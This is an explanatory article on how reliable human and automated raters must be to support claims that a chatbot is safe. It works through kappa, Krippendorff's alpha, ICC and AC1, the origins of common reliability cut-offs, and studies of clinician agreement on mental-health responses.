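# How reliable human raters must be to support a claim that an AI model is safe

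## What does a safety claim based on human feedback say?

Human feedback on an AI chatbot consists of people's judgments of its responses, such as which of two answers is better, whether an answer breaks a rule, or how good it is on a scale. The raters range from crowdworkers to psychiatrists. Developers train their models on these judgments, then often collect more of them as evidence that the finished model is safe. A safety claim states how often a model behaves unsafely under given conditions, or how much less often it does so than another model. How much to believe such a claim depends partly on how consistent the raters were, and partly on whether their mistakes tended to make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

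OpenAI made a claim of this sort on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. The update was for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, are thinking about suicide, or depend on the chatbot emotionally. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. They found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model in the mental-health conversations (n=677), 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide (n=630), and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance (n=507). The reviewers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability.

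Clinicians disagreed about whether a response was acceptable or undesired on roughly a quarter of the responses. This may matter little if the disagreements are random, because random errors would, if anything, make the improvement look smaller than it is. But if some of the errors favor the new model, for example because clinicians like its style, then part of the 39 to 52% improvement may not be real. The agreement figure can't show whether the errors were random or favored one model.

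The post's headline figure is a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of the desired behavior. That estimate compares the October model with the August version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o, and the figures for the separate areas come from real ChatGPT traffic. In an automated test on more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, the share of compliant responses rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliant ones fell by about 89%. For mental health alone, the improvement was therefore 39%, 65% or 89%. All three figures can be right because the older model, the conversations and the grader varied between comparisons.

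### How ratings get into a model

Raters usually affect a chatbot long before anyone tests it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that raters prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviors in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

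*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual sequence:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on examples of good responses.
2. That model writes several responses to the same prompt, and raters compare or rank them. The developer then trains a separate reward model to predict which response the raters would prefer.
3. Further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

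In production, developers repeat this process with new comparisons, new test prompts and revised safety policies. A safety claim therefore applies to a dated version of a model, not to every version with the same product name.

The reward model gives each response a score, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If response A scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B scores *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). This chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and about 95% if A scores 3 points higher.

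When 73% of raters pick A, training pushes the gap between the two scores towards 1, whether the other 27% were careless or had a considered reason to prefer B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats the method as a problem in statistics, describes the preferences as noisy and possibly different from person to person, but the single score doesn't separate noise from real differences. An error that all the raters share is worse in one respect, because it produces no disagreement and the reward model scores the mistaken choice higher.

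Some developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves (Kuwata, 2026, *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*). This is simpler, but it starts from the same human choices.

### What the raters were doing

Besides supplying these training labels, raters grade the finished model, as the clinicians did when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They also check automated graders, which are AI models that score responses in place of people. A safety claim may depend on any or all of this work, and evidence that raters are reliable in one job does not show that they are reliable in another.

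The same people may also help both to train a model and to evaluate it. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, who between them wrote ideal responses, analyzed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models and gave general guidance. The post does not specify whether the clinicians who wrote ideal responses also rated the results. If they did, a high rating could partly mean that the model had learned to write like them. That isn't necessarily bad, since they are experts, but it is weaker evidence than a good rating from a clinician who took no part in the training.

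Automated graders exist because human grading doesn't scale. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a test of 77 model variants on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in mental-health crises. That was too many for a panel of clinicians to read, so Transluce used automated judges to score the conversations and human labeling as one way to check the judges.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their chance-corrected reliability was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge then scored the same conversations with the same rubric, and its agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81. This is decent evidence that the judge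 can stand in for those clinicians on those conversations, but not that it is more correct than they are, because it was scored on how well it matched their majority verdict, even where that verdict was wrong.

Experts wrote the scoring criteria for MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented in September 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently drafted criteria for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, a third reviewed the drafts, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses. Measuring whether specialists agree on what a good answer should contain is different from measuring how accurately the grader applies their criteria.

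### Rates, comparisons and policies

Safety claims also differ in content. Some are about an absolute rate, such as the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses to users in crisis are unsafe. Others are that a model is safer than the previous one, or that it follows a written policy.

A claim about an absolute rate is the hardest to support, because every rater error directly affects the reported rate. It also requires test conversations that resemble real use, but developers often deliberately choose ones that don't. OpenAI selects test conversations that are likely to draw bad responses, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of real conversations about psychosis go wrong. Conversations about psychosis are also rare in real use. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency.

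A comparison between two models can still be valid despite a fair amount of rater error, provided that raters err in the same way on both. One safeguard is to hide from raters which model wrote each response. Bentley's clinicians were blinded in this way, but OpenAI does not say whether its clinicians were.

Percentage changes are also hard to interpret without starting rates. A 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 5% to about 3%, and the October post gives no starting rates for the clinicians' comparison. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the share of safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, unsafe responses fell by 75%. This post gives neither the starting rate nor any figure for agreement between raters.

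Readers also should not multiply reductions from separate comparisons to get a total. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the August GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer non-ideal responses to mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. Combining that with the further 65% reduction for the October update would give a total reduction of about 74% from GPT-4o. The clinicians who compared the October model directly with GPT-4o found a 39% reduction. These results do not contradict each other, because they come from different conversations and measurements.

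The same model's score can change even when the test's name does not. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a score of 0.507 on emotional reliance for the August model and warned that the new test might evolve. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 0.688 for the same model. Only scores from the same round are safe to compare. Within the November round, the newer GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly lower than the October model on mental health (0.883 against 0.944), while early measurements on live traffic pointed to a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. A claim that a model is "safer than the last model" may also hold for only some dangers. For its voice model GPT-Live-1, OpenAI reported in July 2026 a rise from 0.89 to 0.96 on self-harm and a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional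 reliance.

The scores in these system cards measure how often responses comply with OpenAI's policies. Each score is the share of responses in which an automated grader finds nothing that the relevant policy disallows. A written policy narrows the question, which probably makes it easier for raters to agree. But it also limits how well their agreement supports a safety claim, because a rater who applies the policy perfectly will pass a harmful response if the policy permits it.

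Actual claims often mix these kinds. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's statement that newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. This statement combines a rate, a comparison and a claim about policy, and each needs its own support.

### One hundred responses

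The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an invented example. Two raters, A and B, each read the same 100 responses and either flag a response as unsafe or pass it.

| Raters' verdicts | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Only A flags it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Only B flags it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both pass it | 6 | 73 | 79 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

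Prevalence is the share of responses that are truly unsafe, here 20%. Agreement is the share of responses on which the raters give the same answer. Both raters flag 11 responses and both pass 79, so agreement is 90%. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that a rater flags. Rater A flags 12 of the 20, so A's sensitivity is 60%. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that a rater passes. A passes 76 of the 80, so A's specificity is 95%. Rater B has the same sensitivity and specificity as A.

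The raters agree on 90% of the responses but miss 40% of the unsafe ones. They are both wrong on seven of the 90 responses where they agree, and six of those seven are unsafe responses that both passed. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two diagnostic tests "could agree and both be wrong." Two raters who passed every response without reading it would agree 100% of the time and have a sensitivity of zero.

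Sending only the disagreements to a third, better rater doesn't correct the errors that A and B share. A third rater who is never wrong would label all ten disputed responses correctly, raising the number of unsafe responses caught from 12 to 14. The six unsafe responses that A and B both passed would still be missed, because nobody checks them again. The FDA advises against estimating accuracy this way and says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the cases where the two sides agree.

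Bias is error that tends in one direction, so unlike random error, it does not average out as the sample grows. Out of 100 responses, Rater A misses eight unsafe ones and wrongly flags four safe ones, which gives a measured unsafe rate of 16% when the true rate is 20%. With 10,000 responses and the same error rates, A would report 1,600 unsafe responses instead of 2,000, with much more statistical confidence.

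Reliability is how far the ratings would stay the same if other raters, or the same raters again, did the work. Agreement between A and B is some evidence of reliability, but it can overstate it, because two raters who each flagged 16 of the 100 responses at random would still agree on about 73. Statisticians therefore prefer coefficients that correct for chance, such as kappa. The 73 falls within OpenAI's range of 71 to 77% only by coincidence, since chance agreement depends on how often raters flag responses, which the October post doesn't report. Validity is whether the ratings measure what the study set out to measure. If raters are asked about danger but reward a warm tone, their ratings may be very reliable and still not valid.

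All of this depends on the columns marked "truly," which come from a reference standard, the best available answer against which to check raters or tests. In medicine that might be a laboratory culture or a later diagnosis. For chatbot responses it is usually the judgment of more people. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 1.000 for a method of picking out mental-health conversations, with human review as the standard. Human review seems reasonable there, since people can generally tell whether a conversation is about mental health. It is harder to judge whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on that question. Where no reference standard exists, the FDA tells test makers not to use the terms sensitivity and specificity and to report only agreement, separately for positive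 and negative results.

Prevalence matters because the same raters can do tolerably on one set of responses and very badly on another. If A rates 1,000 responses and only one is unsafe, then at a specificity of 95%, A will wrongly flag about 50 safe responses and have a slightly better than even chance of catching the unsafe one. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection systems, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

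## How is rater reliability measured, and where do its thresholds come from?

Statisticians have proposed many coefficients that correct raw agreement for chance. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a 1988 comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. Four coefficients cover most ratings of AI responses: Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and Gwet's AC1.

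None of these corrects for badly collected ratings. Raters have to work independently, from the same written instructions, on a roughly random sample of the material. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists practices that raise agreement without making the ratings any easier for outsiders to reproduce. Researchers may choose raters who know one another or have a stake in the result, train them without documenting how, or let them settle doubtful cases by discussion. Expert panels are especially prone to this problem. Psychiatrists who have spent months drafting guidelines together may agree well with one another but not with a psychiatrist from outside the project.

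### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort items into categories:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater had kept their own label totals but assigned the labels at random. Raters A and B from the invented example each flagged 16 of 100 responses and agreed on 90. Chance agreement is 0.16 × 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.73, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.63. This means A and B achieved 17 of the 27 percentage points of agreement possible above chance.

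The same calculation shows that OpenAI's 71 to 77% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of responses its clinicians judged undesired. If each clinician judged half of them undesired, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each judged a fifth undesired, chance alone would produce 68% agreement and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

Cohen's original kappa works only for two raters and unordered categories. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) lists later extensions, including a weighted kappa that counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement and versions for more than two raters.

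### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, who studies communication, developed alpha for content analysis, in which people code newspaper articles and similar material. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each judge ten items as 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.40. Their 20 ratings contain 14 zeros and six ones, so two ratings drawn at random would differ 44% of the time, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is 0.44. Alpha is therefore only about 0.10, although they agree on 60% of the items.

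For yes-or-no labels, each disagreement counts as 1. For ordered or numerical ratings, the formula uses squared distances, so a one-step difference counts for much less than a four-step difference. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, because it uses the pairs of ratings each item has and drops items that only one person rated. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four raters score 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave seven of the 48 cells empty. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

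The gap can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the order of the scale was counted and 0.48 when it was ignored, because most disagreements were only one step apart. A developer who grades harm by severity should use the ordered version and say so before seeing which version gives the better result.

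With two raters and yes-or-no labels, alpha and kappa are usually close. For A and B, both are 0.63. They differ more when one rater uses a category much more often than the other. Kappa's chance agreement is calculated from each rater's own category frequencies, while alpha's is calculated from all the ratings pooled together. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can therefore be higher when raters disagree systematically about how common a category is.

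*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) includes data that show the effect, though it is small. Two neurologists sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologist from Winnipeg called 56% of the patients certain cases, and the one from New Orleans called 30% certain. They agreed on 43% of the patients. Kappa for these ratings is 0.21, and alpha is 0.18.

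### One rater or the average of several

The ICC is for numerical scores, such as a rating of helpfulness from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose every rater scores every response. The scores vary because the responses differ (*V*<sub>items</sub>), because some raters are harsher than others (*V*<sub>raters</sub>), and for reasons particular to one rater on one response (*V*<sub>error</sub>). For a single rater:

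ICC = *V*<sub>items</sub> / (*V*<sub>items</sub> + *V*<sub>raters</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub>)

For the average of *k* raters, the formula divides the unwanted variation by *k*:

ICC<sub>*k*</sub> = *V*<sub>items</sub> / (*V*<sub>items</sub> + (*V*<sub>raters</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub>) / *k*)

If the three variances are 4, 1 and 3, one rater's scores have an ICC of 0.50 and the average of four raters has an ICC of 0.80. A researcher who only wants to rank the responses can leave out *V*<sub>raters</sub>, since a uniformly harsh rater doesn't change the order. Leaving it out raises the ICCs to 0.57 and 0.84. So 0.50 and 0.84 can both be correct ICCs for the same ratings, which makes an ICC hard to interpret unless its form is reported. Shrout and Fleiss gave guidelines for choosing among six forms in *Intraclass correlations* (1979). In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass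 Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), Koo and Li count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used.

The step from one rater to several follows the Spearman–Brown formula. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*r*<sub>*k*</sub> = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At *r* = 0.50, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, rising to 0.80 with four raters and 0.90 with nine. At *r* = 0.30, it takes ten raters to get past 0.80. Averaging can therefore turn mediocre individual ratings into a fairly dependable score, but the last few points of reliability require many more raters.

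The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so averaging their ratings does not remove a bias they share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a bias towards whichever response comes first, which shifts the verdicts without making them less consistent.

The reliability figure for averaged ratings applies only when ratings are averaged. If a developer tests a panel of five but has one person label each response in routine work, the single-rater figure is the relevant one. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, can be misread in the same way because it also measures the reliability of an average. It can be close to 1 even if one rater scores every response two points higher than another.

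### Rare unsafe responses

Suppose two raters each catch 90% of unsafe responses and correctly pass 90% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. On an unsafe response, they agree if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. The calculation is the same for safe responses, so the raters agree on 82% of all responses regardless of how many are unsafe.

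If half the responses are unsafe, each rater flags half of all responses, so chance agreement is 50%. With observed agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

If 100 of 10,000 responses (1%) are unsafe, each rater flags 90 of the unsafe responses and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, or 1,080 in total. Two people who each flag 10.8% of responses at random would agree on 0.108² + 0.892² = 80.7% of them. The observed 82% is barely higher, so kappa falls to (0.820 − 0.807) / (1 − 0.807), or about 0.07, even though the raters are as accurate as before.

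Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 largely to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no labels, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of responses that the two raters flag. Because Gwet assumes that raters guess only on difficult items, this estimate can't exceed 50%, whereas kappa's approaches 100% as flags become rare. AC1 suits categorical ratings in which one category dominates, and it has versions for more raters and categories.

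| Truly unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Chance that one rater flags what the other flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 36% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 17% |

AC1 is only a partial solution because it also changes with prevalence, in the opposite direction. It is highest when raters' flags are least likely to be correct. At 1% prevalence, only 90 of a rater's 1,080 flags (8%) are correct. Raters A and B from the earlier example have an AC1 of 0.86, even though each misses 40% of the unsafe responses.

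The low kappa, on the other hand, contains real information. For two equally accurate raters with independent errors, kappa can be written as

κ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the true share of unsafe responses and *f* is the share that each rater flags. The denominator is the total variation in a rater's verdicts, and the numerator is the part that comes from real differences between safe and unsafe responses. Kappa is thus a close relative of the ICC. When only 1% of responses are unsafe, there are few real differences to find, and most of the variation in verdicts is error.

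The score of 0.07 is a reason for caution when using these flags to find unsafe responses, but it is a poor measure of the raters' skill, since the same people would score 0.64 on a balanced set. To score 0.64 at 1% prevalence while still catching 90% of unsafe responses, they would have to raise their specificity from 90% to about 99.6%.

Raters will usually get a higher kappa on a test set of deliberately difficult conversations than on ordinary traffic, so the first figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of the second. Publishing the full two-by-two table of verdicts is more useful, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from it. They can also see how often the raters agreed on flags and how often they agreed on passes, which the FDA asks test makers to report separately.

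The measured rate can also be wrong even when the coefficient is good. Each of the two raters would report an unsafe rate of 10.8% when the true rate is 1%.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually compare a coefficient with a published scale. The best-known scale, from Landis and Koch, divides kappa into six bands, from "poor" to "almost perfect." Landis and Koch needed words to describe the agreement between the two neurologists, who had classified 69 patients from New Orleans as well as the Winnipeg patients. The neurologists agreed on 48% of the New Orleans patients, with a kappa of 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. They did not derive them from data or from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

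Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold has a stronger basis. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. This is because random error in ratings weakens any correlation calculated from them. In classical test theory, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of each variable's reliability. A true correlation of 0.30 between two hand-coded variables would be observed as 0.24 if both have a reliability of 0.80, and as 0.20 if both have 0.667. In *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, published on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, Google data scientists use the same square roots to correct comparisons between ordinary raters and experts.

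This argument is about detecting correlations in the modest samples of 1970s content analysis. With several thousand items, a correlation of 0.20 is easy to detect. Krippendorff allowed tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and in 2004 he called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard." Jean Carletta brought both thresholds into computational linguistics in 1996, applying them to kappa as well as alpha, and language researchers have used them ever since.

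Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 scale comes from psychological testing, and he called such criteria "rules of thumb" in the title of his article. The scale goes back at least to a 1981 paper he wrote with Sara Sparrow on assessing adaptive behavior (everyday living skills). The test publisher Pearson (2017) credits both papers when it applies the scale to the Vineland, a test of those skills. The scale reflects a judgment about what is clinically useful and resembles earlier ones, including Landis and Koch's. Cicchetti did not calculate it from the consequences of errors.

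Koo and Li published their ICC bands in a chiropractic journal, also as a rule of thumb. Their scale is stricter than Cicchetti's. They apply it to the confidence interval around the ICC, so an estimate of 0.80 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.90 is "moderate to good." They suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters, which is sensible advice on study design but doesn't explain why "good" begins at 0.75.

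In the 1978 edition of *Psychometric Theory*, Jum Nunnally accepted lower reliability for research, where 0.80 is often enough, but set a minimum of 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for important decisions that depend on one person's test score. His concern was the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). At a reliability of 0.90, the error is still almost a third of the standard deviation. On an IQ-type scale with a standard deviation of 15, that is 4.7 points, so a 95% interval extends about nine points either side of the score.

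Nunnally's argument applies directly when a rating decides one case, such as whether to block a response or alert someone about a user. It applies less directly to an average over thousands of responses, where random errors in numerical scores largely cancel. But errors in yes-or-no labels cancel only if false flags and misses are equal in number, as the 10.8% example shows.

The scales classify ordinary results differently. The last column of this table shows how each one classifies 0.63, the value of both kappa and alpha for raters A and B.

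| Scale | Written for | Cut-offs | What 0.63 would count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Cicchetti | Kappa and ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75–1 excellent | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent | Moderate |
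| Krippendorff's textbook | Alpha | 0.80 or more; 0.667–0.80 for tentative conclusions | Too low even for tentative conclusions |
| Nunnally | Test scores | 0.90 or more for decisions about individuals | Far too low for such decisions |

"Fair" reliability ends at 0.40 on Landis and Koch's scale but begins at 0.40 on Cicchetti's. Readers therefore can't learn much from OpenAI's description of its clinicians' reliability as "fair", especially as the figure OpenAI published was raw agreement, which neither scale covers.

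### Are the cut-offs worth keeping?

The conventional thresholds for kappa have no connection to the harm that rating errors cause. In the invented examples, A and B have a kappa of 0.63 and each miss 40% of unsafe responses, while the 90%-accurate raters have a kappa of 0.64 on the balanced set and each miss 10%. Every scale in the table gives the two pairs the same label. Kappa also counts a missed suicide risk and an unnecessary warning as equal disagreements, although the missed risk is usually much worse.

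Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.8 rule for human labels used to train a machine, the use closest to RLHF. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five categories. They then corrupted the labels to produce 200 datasets with kappas from 0 to 1, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network ignored much of the noise, even at very low kappas, and matched the true labels more often than it matched the raters' labels. When the raters overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels contained the same error, its measured accuracy was too high.

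This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the inputs very strongly predicted the correct label, but it could appear even above 0.8 when they predicted it weakly. A model can therefore look better than it is even if its data pass the usual test, and some data that fail the test are perfectly good for training. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can work and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements. One check is to test whether one rater's labels predict another's on the items where the two disagree. A correlation suggests a systematic difference, but its absence doesn't rule one out.

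In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, Gwet raises the more basic problem that the usual practice ignores sampling error. Most scales call a coefficient of 0.50 "moderate," but with two raters, two categories and ten items, it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. In his simulations, ratings generated at random sometimes earned the label "excellent."

Gwet still uses the scales. He calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, adds these probabilities from the top band down, and assigns the label of the band where the total first exceeds 95%. He thinks the choice of scale matters less than using it this way, but he rejects Joseph Fleiss's scale because its middle band, from 0.40 to 0.75, is too wide to be helpful.

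Cut-offs are also useful because a developer who has to name a minimum before collecting ratings can't decide afterwards that 0.45 was good enough. A familiar scale also helps readers notice a rubric that isn't working. If trained raters get an alpha of 0.30 on a reasonably balanced set of responses, the instructions are probably ambiguous or the raters hold different views about safety. The developer should find out which before publishing an unsafe rate. These reasons justify using cut-offs to catch bad measurement, but they don't justify treating a pass as evidence that the model is safe. Cut-offs also need an exception for sets in which unsafe responses are rare, because even good raters can score far below the cut-off on them.

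Krippendorff's position is closer to the objection than to the common use of his numbers. In his textbook, he ties the required reliability to the consequences of a wrong conclusion. The software he and Hayes published reports the chance that the true alpha is below a minimum the researcher sets. For the newspaper ratings, with an alpha of 0.76 and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81, that chance is about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80. The ratings are therefore almost certainly reliable enough for a purpose that requires 0.70 but almost certainly not for one that requires 0.80, and someone has to decide which minimum the purpose calls for.

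## How consistently do people judge AI responses?

In published studies, agreement among people rating AI responses ranges from no better than chance to nearly perfect. What the raters had to judge, and by what rules, seems to matter more than their expertise, since one panel of mental-health clinicians agreed well and another hardly at all.

### Early preference data

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment on training language models from human choices, paid labelers picked the best of four pieces of text. Two labelers picked the same one 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. Random picking would produce 25% agreement, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.17 and 0.28. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the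 time, a kappa of about 0.47.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers tried to close this gap by giving labelers detailed instructions, staying in contact and sending feedback. The labelers, who now chose between two summaries, agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with 73% for the researchers. Chance agreement with two options is 50%, so kappa was about 0.45 for both groups. The closer supervision seems to have brought the labelers up to the researchers' level, but the researchers agreed with one another no better than in 2019.

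InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in 2022, after OpenAI had screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers. That rate is within the range OpenAI's clinicians reached in 2025, although the clinicians judged whether single responses were desirable rather than comparing responses. Such data can still be good enough for training if the errors are random, as they were in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, but any one label is weak evidence about which response is better.

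*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) examined the labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, which many researchers use to test training methods. It compared each label with the outputs of eight reward models that score well on a public benchmark. It found that 7% of the labels matched none of the models' outputs, and another 19% matched only one to three. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels.

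These percentages aren't error rates, because the reward models also learned from preference data and often disagreed with one another. So three people relabeled 160 of the pairs, this time with the option of calling both responses good or both bad. On the usual scale, their chance-corrected agreement was fair (above 0.2) in some groups of pairs and moderate (above 0.4) in others.

Yeh and colleagues then looked for the causes. Among the labels that matched no reward model's output and that the three people also rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. But where the three people disagreed with one another, only 2% of the disagreements were due to mistakes. Most of the rest involved different thresholds for an acceptable answer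 (37%), different criteria (29%) or questions that were a matter of taste (28%). More careful raters would therefore correct many wrong labels, but they wouldn't agree much more often on the difficult pairs.

The three people also judged both responses bad in many of the harmlessness pairs, but the original raters had to choose one anyway. A label from such a pair can teach a model which response is less bad, but it is not evidence that the preferred response is safe.

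### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists with a detailed rubric are more consistent, using three certified psychiatrists as raters. The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, substance use and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, which produced 360 responses.

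The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes calibrating. They went through the rating scales, discussed what each score should mean, rated practice examples and talked about where they differed. Each then worked alone and scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. That came to 8,640 scores.

The table gives the ICC for one psychiatrist and for the average of all three, followed by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column shows how many psychiatrists' ratings would have to be averaged to reach an ICC of 0.80, estimated by applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-rater ICC.

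| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Psychiatrists needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 12 |
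| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 10 |
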